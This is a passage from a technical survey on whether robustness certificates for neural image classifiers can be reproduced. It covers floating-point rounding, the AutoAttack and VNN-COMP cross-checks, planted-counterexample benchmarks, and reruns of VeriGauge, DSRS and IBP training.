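| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 is mainly due to the size of the inputs relative to ε. Rounding error grows with the norm of the input vector, which is about 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε on EMNIST-ByClass. On CIFAR-10 the rounding allowance was on average slightly larger than L·ε, so an image needed about twice the usual margin. The network's size doesn't explain the loss, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point.

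The allowance assumes that every rounding error takes its worst possible value and that all of them push in the same direction, so the 19 points lost on CIFAR-10 do not mean that 19% of the certificates were false. Murray's attack found no false certificate among these images at the standard ε.

Other verifiers can lose even more certified accuracy. Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, part of the ERAN toolkit, which also allows for rounding. (GPUPoly certifies in the maximum norm, so Murray gave it a smaller region that lies inside the Euclidean one.) When GPUPoly's analysis and the network both used 64-bit arithmetic, certified accuracy was 41.26% on CIFAR-10, 49.43% on Fashion MNIST and 97.09% on MNIST. When both used 32-bit arithmetic, it fell to 0.02%, 0.02% and 90.46%. Murray also kept the analysis in 64-bit arithmetic and allowed only for the network's 32-bit rounding, which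 gave 3.00%, 17.49% and 96.73%. Most of the loss on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST therefore came from the allowance for rounding in the network, while most of the smaller loss on MNIST came from rounding in GPUPoly's own calculations.

### Precision and order of addition in deployment

A certificate can also fail because the network runs on different hardware or software from what the verifier assumed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity published attacks of this kind in 2025, and *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) summarizes them. The attacks use hidden switches that respond to the computing environment instead of the network's input. One switch computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A network with this switch can behave well in the verifier's number format but badly in the format its users run.

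Other switches detect the order in which a program adds numbers, which can differ between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. Szász gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic, where the exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2:

| Order of addition | Computed result | Limits from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

A verifier that adds the two small numbers first computes an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2. A deployed program that adds them one at a time gets 2⁵³, which is outside that interval. So interval arithmetic can also lead to a false certificate if the verifier and the deployed network add in different orders. Murray's allowance covers any order of addition within a layer's sums. Szász reports that two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, can also handle different orders, but the paper on them was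 still in preparation in February 2026.

The success of Jia and Rinard's attack also depended on which program computed the convolutions. With the same weights and verifier, it succeeded in between 8 and 32 of 64 cases. The program with 32 successes used Winograd convolution, a fast method known for larger rounding errors.

Some software also departs from the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces 32-bit results smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. The effect on the scores is normally tiny, and Murray derived a slightly larger allowance that covers it.

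Rounding error is a more serious problem at lower precision. Many deployed networks use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, and the float16 format keeps only 11 significant binary digits. When Murray ran the image networks in float16, the false certificates had radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in float32. In float64, the radii were below 10⁻¹⁴.

No one in these studies obtained useful certificates for float16. Murray's certifier and a version of GPUPoly that Murray adapted to the format both certified no inputs. One reason is that the worst-case rounding error of a sum grows with the number of terms. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, each with a relative error of up to 1/2,048, so the allowance for rounding error can exceed the sum. A certificate for the 32-bit version of a network does not apply to a 16-bit copy, because the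 copy has different weights as well as coarser arithmetic.

### Rounding as an explanation for gaps between papers

Rounding errors are very unlikely to explain a gap of several percentage points between two papers that study ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic. The CIFAR-10 network allows a rough check. It classifies 57.74% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at ε = 0.141 is 35.95%. About 2,200 images therefore lose certification as ε rises from 0 to 0.141. If they lose it at an even rate, a shift in ε of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the largest radius of Murray's float32 counterexamples, would change the result for about 0.03 images. Stopping power iteration too early, by contrast, can overstate a radius by more than half.

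By the same calculation, a shift of 0.009 in float16 would affect about 140 images, or 1.4 percentage points, so 16-bit arithmetic could plausibly account for a small gap.

A large gap is also likely if one paper's certifier allows for rounding error and the other's does not. Murray's figures for CIFAR-10, 35.95% without allowing for rounding error and 16.96% with it, come from the same weights and test images. Someone who reran a published network with the more careful certifier would get less than half the original certified accuracy, although neither calculation was wrong and the network was no less robust. Switching GPUPoly from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic could make a published result disappear almost completely.

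The rounding errors themselves matter most when someone hostile supplies the network, as in the attacks constructed by Murray and by Zombori and colleagues. An attacker can also make the network look less suspicious by spreading its huge weights over many layers. When Zombori and colleagues did this with 20 or 50 layers, MIPVerify still missed the problem in almost every case. A rerun would reproduce the false figure, as it would for the rescaled network on which GloRo's certifier gave a false result.

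Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations of a network their results cover. To compare two papers, a reader also needs to know how each paper's certifier rounds. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), for example, states that all its figures come from 64-bit arithmetic without outward rounding, except for one listed set of certificates that its authors rechecked more strictly.

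## Cross-checks by attacks and by rival verifiers

Researchers can also check a published robustness figure without reimplementing the method behind it. They can attack the network, run rival verifiers on it, or test a verifier on networks for which they already know the right answer.

### AutoAttack

Many papers report only accuracy under attack. A weak attack makes this figure too high, and anyone who repeats the same attack will get the same inflated figure.

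Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked 49 networks from recent conference papers. They used the original weights where they could get them and otherwise retrained the networks with the original code. In 48 cases they measured a lower accuracy than the paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight, and one network's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. In the remaining case the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Nine results for defences that use randomness were also lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

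Most of the original papers had relied on projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack changes the image in steps that increase a loss function, and moves it back within ε of the original whenever a step goes too far. Papers usually fixed the step size in advance. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss then tended to level off early, so taking many steps did not make the attack strong. Their version starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point so far.

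The usual loss function, cross-entropy, can fail completely. Let zᵢ be the score of a wrong class i, pᵢ its probability and z the score of the right class. The gradient of the loss is then

Σ pᵢ · (gradient of zᵢ − gradient of z)

If the right class's score exceeds every other score by more than about 104, a 32-bit program rounds every pᵢ to zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow. Goodfellow used the same kind of saturation against CLEVER. Multiplying the last layer by a large constant can create such gaps without changing any prediction. The certified radius also stays the same, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant grow by the same factor. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, the same as for scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000.

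Papers also tended to try only one kind of attack. Croce and Hein's package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of the improved gradient attack, one for each loss. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and Square Attack, which uses random search without gradients. The table shows the accuracy (in %) under each attack of four CIFAR-10 networks, published separately by Atzmon, Xiao, Wang and Qin, each with co-authors.

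| Network | No attack | Published, under attack | Gradient attack, cross-entropy | Gradient attack, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Wang | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Qin | 86.28 | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |

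A second team that attacked Wang's network with cross-entropy alone would have got 69.62%, close to the published 66.9%, and would probably have called the result reproduced. On Atzmon's network the same attack almost entirely failed because nearly all the gradients were zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

Certificates can show how much further a stronger attack could lower a network's accuracy. The most robust MNIST network in the study came from a paper on certified training, which had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack and 93.32% certified accuracy. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack to 93.96%. If the certificates are valid, no attack could lower it by more than another 0.64 points.

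### The threat model

A defender can fairly reject an attack that uses inputs the original claim doesn't cover. Croce and Hein define the threat model as the set of inputs that lie within ε of the original and within the permitted range, usually pixel values from 0 to 1. An altered image with a pixel at 1.02 therefore doesn't refute the claim. An image with a small L2 change also doesn't refute an L∞ claim if any pixel changes by more than ε. Small differences in ε matter too. Croce and Hein list networks tested at ε = 8/255 separately from those tested at 0.031, which is 1.2% smaller.

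Randomized defences need extra care, because an input that fools the network once may not fool it again. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient calculations at each step and reported mean accuracy over five runs.

Square Attack alone reduced the accuracy of Xiao's network to 20.44%. This attack needs the network's scores but not its gradients, so the claim would fail even if it covered only attackers who cannot compute gradients.

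### RobustBench and automated attacks

AutoAttack became the standard test through RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covers more than 120 models under fixed threat models (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). Over 80 of the models can be downloaded through an accompanying library, so other researchers can attack the same weights. The leaderboard shows each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). The second figure matters because an attack designed for one defence may succeed where AutoAttack fails. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test.

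Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that, despite standard tests, many evaluations still use mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under identical conditions. Two teams that report using the same attack may therefore have run implementations of different strength.

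Designing an attack for a particular defence used to require an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do it. The paper's agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real-world ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These results date from March 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then, so the current rates are probably far higher.

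### Rules of the verifier competition

A second verifier can confirm a certificate by independently proving the same claim, which a failed attack cannot do. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organizers run all tools on the same networks and properties, with the same time limits and on machines of equal cost. Teams choose their settings before the final test sets become public, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). For each task, a tool can report that the property holds, report that it fails, or reach no verdict.

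A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organizers usually don't know the true answer, so if tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. The organizers then run that input through the network with a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the input violates the property, every tool that "proved" the property was wrong; otherwise, the tool that supplied the input was wrong. This rule works well because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a false proof goes unpenalized if no rival tool finds a counterexample.

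*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a suspicious result. A verifier called ACT proved all 200 robustness properties in a benchmark of small vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. Yet ACT solved only 24.5% of the tasks in one convolutional image benchmark and 3.3% in another with simpler networks. The verifier Marabou had also proved 100% of the transformer benchmark in 2023, but those proofs later turned out to be unsound. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition can't determine whether they are. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

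### Wrong answers in 2025 and 2026

The counts below cover the main track and combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
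| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports scores with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine but not on another. The tolerance added 433 wrong answers. All of them were proofs, since each tool's count of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as its count of errors rose. SobolBox, which estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimization, produced 382 of them. Its developer acknowledges that its proofs are not sound.

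Some of the other 51 proofs may have been correct, because a tolerance can lead the checker to accept a counterexample to a true property. Suppose a network returns its input x unchanged, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1. This property is true, but if the checker accepts inputs up to 1.000001, then x = 1.000001 counts as a counterexample and a correct proof loses 150 points.

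The 2026 rules avoid this by requiring the input to meet its limits exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result in borderline cases still depends on which program runs the network.

Agate accounts for most of the large total for 2026, and its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output. Agate got no credit for any counterexample, so its 955 errors are little evidence about its proofs. The report gives no causes for the other 180 errors. NeuralSAT's errors rose from 5 to 94, with 86 of the 94 on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. Both reports list the same version of its code, so the increase may reflect new tasks or stricter checks more than new bugs. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers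 on that benchmark but scored zero because of the penalties for its errors. If it had left those 86 tasks unanswered, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

Vibecheck, a new verifier built in two months with the AI tool Claude Code, came second in 2026 with no wrong answers in the main track.

### Model conversion and file formats

Verifiers can also disagree because they have analysed different problems. Each tool reads the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file, then translates both into its own internal form. The original version of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

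Small differences in translation can reverse a tool's answer. Agate's parser, for example, could not handle strict inequalities. Treating "greater than" as "greater than or equal to" would change the answer for an input with tied scores, the case that GloRo's code handled incorrectly.

Errors in translating the network are harder to see. Some tools' counterexample files listed outputs that differed from what ONNX Runtime computed for the same input, so the organizers ignored the listed values and recomputed them. The reports do not show whether rounding or faulty conversion caused the differences. A difference in the seventh digit is probably rounding, while a large one suggests that the tool analysed a different network. Comparing the outputs of the original and converted networks on a few random inputs before verification would catch many such errors, but not a mistake in how the verifier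 bounds a layer.

### Planted counterexamples

Competition results cannot expose a false proof if no tool can find a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks to contain counterexamples that only they knew about.

They began with random inputs and labels. For half the inputs, they picked a secret point almost exactly ε away and trained the network to misclassify it. They also trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else within ε. These aims conflict, and a strongly misclassified point is easy for an attack to find, so the training stopped trying to increase the wrong class's lead once it reached 0.01. The training also reused the attacks from the last 300 rounds, because defending against only the newest ones undid the defence against older ones.

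Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and kept only the planted counterexamples that neither attack found. This left 206 of the original 260, spread over 26 small networks. In two networks they examined, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly. The networks were trained to hide these points, so the figure of 206 does not indicate how many counterexamples AutoAttack misses in ordinary networks.

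The researchers ran four verifiers on the benchmark, including two versions of Marabou. Any robustness proof for an input with a planted counterexample had to be false.

| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | up to 10 | average pooling | wrong assumption in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | up to 10 | average pooling | the same |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh activation; vision transformers | unknown |
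| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | | |
| PyRAT | 0 | | |

(The first two counts depend on how the tool splits a hard problem into cases. PyRAT and the newer Marabou could not process the transformers.)

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each window of values by its mean, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. In the test networks it did not, and the library returned false bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program.

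Passing the benchmark is weaker evidence that a verifier is sound than failing is that it is unsound, because a verifier that never proves anything would also pass. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved only 25% of the properties that had no planted counterexample.

VNN-COMP 2026 included a 60-task version of the benchmark. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 tasks and Vibecheck in 39, so the best tools can now find many points designed to evade attacks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this version, which may have helped the tool's result. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one.

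Another VNN-COMP benchmark translates 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into ReLU networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution, so the correct answers are known. Four tools answered all 100 correctly in 2026, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, gave 14 wrong answers.

### Shared code and shared assumptions

The pooling bug shows why agreement between verifiers can mislead. NeuralSAT would have confirmed many of α,β-CROWN's false proofs, because both tools took their bounds from the same library, auto_LiRPA. Such overlap is common. Among the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, SuperSimple also builds on auto_LiRPA, n2v is a new version of NNV by largely the same team, and six tools list Gurobi as a required or optional component. Verifiers that share no code can still make the same assumption, for example that the network computes in exact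 arithmetic.

How much a second proof adds depends on what the two tools have in common. PyRAT computes its bounds differently and did not repeat the pooling error, so its agreement with α,β-CROWN is stronger evidence than NeuralSAT's.

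## Reruns of the authors' own code

Rerunning a paper's code should be the easiest way to reproduce its results, especially if the original weights and test images are available. But research code can stop working within a few years, and a successful run is of little use if the team compares its results with the wrong published figures.

### Getting VeriGauge to run

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, reviewed methods for certifying robustness and tested more than 20 of them in a common benchmark. Their toolkit for deterministic methods is VeriGauge. The benchmark's results page, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, covers 17 of these methods. Thirteen of the 17 use code from five earlier projects. Li and colleagues wrote their own versions of the other four and adjusted them to match the reported performance, so a match between those versions and the original papers is weak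 evidence that either is correct.

When Moulton and colleagues tried to rerun the benchmark in 2024, they had difficulty recreating the single software environment in which code from all these projects has to work. The code depends on a part of TensorFlow that version 2 removed. TensorFlow 1 doesn't run on Python 3.8 or later, and current operating systems no longer supply older versions, so the team had to install Python 3.7 separately. They also had to correct a command in one package by hand because it used Python 2 syntax.

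The old code could not work with the driver and software for their modern graphics card, so they switched to an older computer with a GTX 1080, a card similar to the one in the original experiments. The program then used up the computer's memory and crashed. After they added 64 GB of disk space as overflow memory, the program got further, but then tried to reserve 18.5 GB on a graphics card that had 8 GB.

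The team finally got results by running only one method, k-ReLU, on one network design, a digit classifier with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. Sixteen other tests also finished, but the team had not examined them in detail when it published.

Moulton and colleagues recommend that researchers archive their software, document it fully and distribute it in containers, which package a program together with the exact versions of everything it needs. A container would have solved most of the problems with Python and TensorFlow, though not the shortage of graphics memory.

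### The five accuracy figures

The team compared five results with the published ones and found differences of up to 7.87 percentage points, some of which they call "quite profound". All five are clean accuracies (the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly), so the comparison doesn't test any certificate.

The five labels in the logs describe how Li and colleagues trained each network, whether by ordinary training, on attacked images (adversarial training), or against a certified bound (certified training). Moulton and colleagues misread the labels as increasingly severe tests, from unaltered images to "certified adversarial examples".

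The gaps arise because the published figures came from all 10,000 test images, while the rerun used a small subset. The benchmark page explains that all the verifiers were tested on one fixed set of 100 images, and it gives the networks' clean accuracy on that set as well:

| Network's training | Published, 10,000 images | Rerun | Published, 100 images | Standard error for 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
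| Ordinary | 95.05% | 95% | 95% | 2.2 points |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 98.00% | 98% | 98% | 1.4 points |
| Certified, ε = 0.1 | 96.89% | 96% | 96% | 1.7 points |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.3 | 83.27% | 78% | 78% | 3.7 points |
| Certified, ε = 0.3 | 35.87% | 28% | 28% | 4.8 points |

The rerun matched the published figure for the 100 images in all five cases, although Moulton and colleagues present the work as an example of the reproducibility crisis.

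Although each log has 200 lines, two entries for each of the 100 images would fit the evidence better than 200 different images. With 200 different images, an accuracy could also end in half a percent, and five accuracies would all be whole percentages by chance only about once in 32 times.

Even without the second set of published figures, sampling error could have explained the gaps. For an accuracy p measured on n random images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.3587 and n = 100, it is 4.8 percentage points, so the largest gap is 1.6 standard errors. Sampling error alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. The second largest gap, 5.27 points, is 1.4 standard errors. The two gaps are not independent evidence of a problem, because both networks classified the same images and a slightly harder set than average can lower both accuracies.

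Moulton and colleagues also report the largest gap as a relative difference of 21.94%, which makes it look more serious only because the network's accuracy was low.

### The certified results

The logs probably do contain certification results, but the team seems to have misread them. The team gives the example line "7900 True 0 60.05 1" and explains that "True" means the image is robust and that 60.05 is an upper bound on the network's output. But according to the benchmark page, k-ReLU certified none of the 100 images on any of these five networks and reached the 60-second time limit every time. More likely, the line means that the network classified image 7,900 correctly and that k-ReLU timed out after 60.05 seconds without a certificate. If so, counting the lines marked "True" would give the clean accuracy, as it apparently did.

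The team also could not find a test called "Empirical Robust Accuracy", which is the benchmark page's name for accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. PGD is among the 16 tests that finished. Comparing those results with the published table could have repeated the same mistake, since the last network's accuracy under attack is 34.08% on the full test set but 26% on the 100 images.

Moulton and colleagues make a more basic error about incomplete verification. They leave incomplete methods out of their discussion because, they write, such methods can't guarantee the absence of adversarial examples when they declare a network robust. But a deterministic incomplete verifier, as Li and colleagues define the term, is sound, so it does give that guarantee. It is incomplete because a refusal to certify an input is inconclusive. The input may have an adversarial example, or the method's bounds may be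 too loose. Every Lipschitz certificate based on an upper bound is of this kind, and so is k-ReLU, the one method whose results the team examined.

The finished tests could still be used to check the survey. They include interval bound propagation and CROWN, for which the benchmark page lists certified accuracies of 80% and 52% on the network with certified training at ε = 0.1. According to the toolkit's own page, Secure Learning Lab's *VeriGauge*, the download includes the raw data from the original experiments, so someone could compare the results image by image.

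Such a comparison would have to allow for the time limit. On the same network, a complete solver certified only 67% of the images, while interval bound propagation certified 80%. A complete method can in principle certify every robust input, but the solver needed 53 seconds per image on average, and any image that took more than 60 seconds counted as not robust. If the interval bounds are sound, at least 80% of the images are robust, and a faster computer could raise the solver's figure by 13 points or more. Interval bound propagation took about a hundredth of a second per image, so its figure should be the same on any machine.

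### Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing

Another rerun went much better. Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing (DSRS), a 2022 paper by the survey's three authors and a colleague, refines the smoothing certificate. Many different networks could have the same probability p of returning the top class under noise, and the standard certificate has to hold for the least robust of them. DSRS also measures the probability under a second noise distribution with a different spread. This rules out some of the least robust possibilities, so DSRS can often certify a larger radius for the same network.

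Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, reran the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the original code and advice from its authors. They trained networks with Gaussian augmentation, which uses noisy images, and with Consistency and SmoothMix, which also encourage stable predictions under noise. They ran the main experiments three times and calculated 95% confidence intervals. Computing time was their main difficulty. Certifying one CIFAR-10 network took more than 25 hours, and in some cases more than 65, so they left out ImageNet.

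Of the 63 CIFAR-10 results in their table, three differ from the published figure by more than 1.7 percentage points, and 24 (38%) are higher. Their summary describes these results slightly too favourably, as within 1.7% of the published values and higher about half the time. No MNIST result is more than 1.5 points off.

Two of the three exceptions belong to the SmoothMix network at a noise level of σ = 0.25. These are the published and rerun certified accuracies at that noise level:

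| Training | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 57.4% → 57.7% | 39.4% → 37.8% | 17.3% → 17.5% |
| Consistency | 62.5% → 62.8% | 52.5% → 52.9% | 37.8% → 39.2% |
| SmoothMix | 64.7% → 60.5% | 55.5% → 53.2% | 41.1% → 42.5% |

The fall from 64.7% to 60.5% needs explaining because it is more than twice the widest margin in the CIFAR-10 table, ±1.8 points. Harder test images or fewer noisy copies would probably have lowered the results in the other two rows as well. A mistake that made every certified radius too small would have lowered all three SmoothMix figures, but the one at radius 0.75 went up.

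The rerun most likely certified a different network. Gupta and colleagues describe training their own networks, and the one in the rerun seems to have traded accuracy at small radii for more robustness at large ones. A different setting in the training program could have caused this. Chance differences between training runs could also have caused it, but the three reruns agreed closely, with an interval of ±0.6 points.

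### Support for the original claim

The main claim about DSRS is that it certifies more than the standard method does on the same network. A rerun can support this claim even if both methods score lower than in the original paper.

The report's main tables don't make this comparison properly, because they print the new DSRS results beside standard results that have no confidence intervals and appear to come from the original paper. For SmoothMix, DSRS appears to do worse, at 60.5% against 63.9%, but the two figures probably belong to different networks.

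A later table is more useful because Gupta and colleagues reran both methods at σ = 0.5. For Gaussian augmentation at radius 0.5, the standard certificate fell from the published 41.3% to 38.8%, and DSRS fell from 42.7% to 40.6%. This is the third of the gaps above 1.7 points, yet DSRS's advantage grew slightly, from 1.4 points to 1.8. The claim has strong support because DSRS did better in 52 of 54 comparisons across nine networks and six radii, with one tie and one loss.

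The rerun also reveals an important limit. DSRS has this advantage when the noise comes from a generalized Gaussian distribution, which the original paper favours. With ordinary Gaussian noise, it did no better than the standard certificate, and usually slightly worse. The average certified radii at σ = 0.5 suggest that the standard method with ordinary noise is the best choice on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Standard, generalized noise | DSRS, generalized noise | Standard, ordinary noise |
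|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.435 | 0.467 | 0.503 |
| Consistency | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.681 |
| SmoothMix | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.713 |

The same ranking of DSRS and the standard method with ordinary noise holds for the six other networks, which started from adversarially trained models. So the published comparison is reproducible, but someone who only wants the largest certified radius on these images would do better with the older method. (The averages for Consistency and SmoothMix also look odd. The gains in certified accuracy in the same table imply that DSRS should have raised both by about 0.02, so some of the figures may come from different runs.)

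### How large a gap needs a cause

How large a gap chance can produce between two teams' results depends mostly on what the teams had in common. If they tested the same weights on different images, chance alone can produce large gaps. The table lists the gaps, in percentage points, that chance would exceed less than 5% of the time. These figures are for a certified accuracy near 50% and a full test set of 10,000 images.

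| Images in the subset | Subset against full test set | Two separate random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

Li and colleagues used 100 images for deterministic methods and 500 for most of their smoothing experiments.

If the weights and images are the same, a deterministic certifier should give the same result for every image as it did in the original run. Even one disagreement needs an explanation, such as a time limit, rounding or a change in the software.

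Randomized smoothing adds new noise in every run, but this has little effect on the results. At a radius of 0.25 and σ = 0.25, where p is about 0.84, the random error in the standard certified radius is about 0.001 with 100,000 noisy copies. Judging by how quickly certified accuracy falls with radius on the published SmoothMix network, about one image in 1,000 has a radius that close to 0.25, so repeating the certification would change the result for one or two images. To explain a gap of 4.2 points, the radii would have to shift by about 0.11.

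A difference in the number of noisy copies matters more, because the lower confidence limit on p falls as the sample shrinks. In the first section's example, with σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and an ideal radius of 0.64, a typical run with a 0.1% chance of error certifies a radius of about 0.63 with 100,000 copies but only about 0.56 with 1,000. The smaller sample lowers the radius of nearly every image, so testing more images does not average out the difference. The confidence level matters much less. At 100,000 copies, accepting a 1% chance of error instead of 0.1% would add only about 0.002 to the radius.

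Retraining the networks adds another source of variation, which three runs are too few to measure well. In the rerun of DSRS, 27 of the 63 published CIFAR-10 figures lie outside the new 95% intervals. That number of misses is no evidence of a problem, because such an interval estimates the average of many reruns, while a published figure may come from a single run with its own random error. If Gupta and colleagues calculated the intervals with the usual multiplier of 1.96, an interval from three runs would contain the result of a fourth, equally good run only about 57% of the time. The intervals contain 36 of the 63 published figures, which is also 57%, though the match is partly luck because results from the same network tend to rise and fall together.

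## Retraining under a common protocol

Retraining a network requires choices that a rerun on fixed weights does not, such as network size, training length and the exact loss function. Papers on certified training seldom keep these choices the same across the methods they compare. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, explain that researchers often copy results for competing methods from earlier papers because retraining and certifying every network takes too much computation. A gap between two such results may come from the methods or from any other difference in how the networks were trained and certified.

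### The missing loss term in interval bound propagation

The clearest case is interval bound propagation (IBP) on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Gowal's 2019 conference paper, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, reports a verified error of 67.96%, or a certified accuracy of 32.04%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues needed IBP as a baseline for their own method, CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter bounds early in training. In the first version of their paper, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (June 2019), they wrote that reproducing the IBP results "is believed to be hard" and put the certified accuracy achievable in practice at 28% to 29%.

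The difference in results had plausible explanations. IBP training mixes an ordinary loss with a robust one, and the balance is hard to tune. The original team had also trained a large network for 3,200 epochs (passes through the training images) on 32 TPUs, Google's AI chips. Zhang and colleagues had used their own code to train smaller networks on a single graphics card.

Two members of the original team, Gowal and Stanforth, joined as co-authors for the second version in November. The group used the original code and network designs, and trained on 32 TPU cores. These had half the memory of the original ones, so the group reduced the batch size (the number of images per weight update) from 1,600 to 1,024. They also lowered the learning rate later in training, which helped slightly. Certified accuracy was 27.32%, only 1.2 points above the best small network in the June version with the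 same final balance of losses. Framework, hardware, schedule and network size therefore explained little of the gap.

In a footnote to the November version, Zhang and colleagues report the main cause, which they learned from the original team. Reaching the published figure required an additional loss on images altered by a PGD attack. With interval bounds as the verifier, certified accuracy was 31.56% with this loss and 26.48% without it. They note in another footnote that the original CIFAR-10 networks were trained at an ε 10% larger than the one used for testing, which the original paper had not stated explicitly.

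The table gives certified accuracy for the largest network design. The retrained networks use the original balance of losses but no attack loss.

| Dataset and ε | Published, exact solver | Published, interval bounds | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.77% | 97.08% | 97.25% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 95.52% | 95.47% | 95.25% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.95% | 91.79% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.12% | 84.99% | 84.63% |
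| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.02% | 44.12% | 41.52% |
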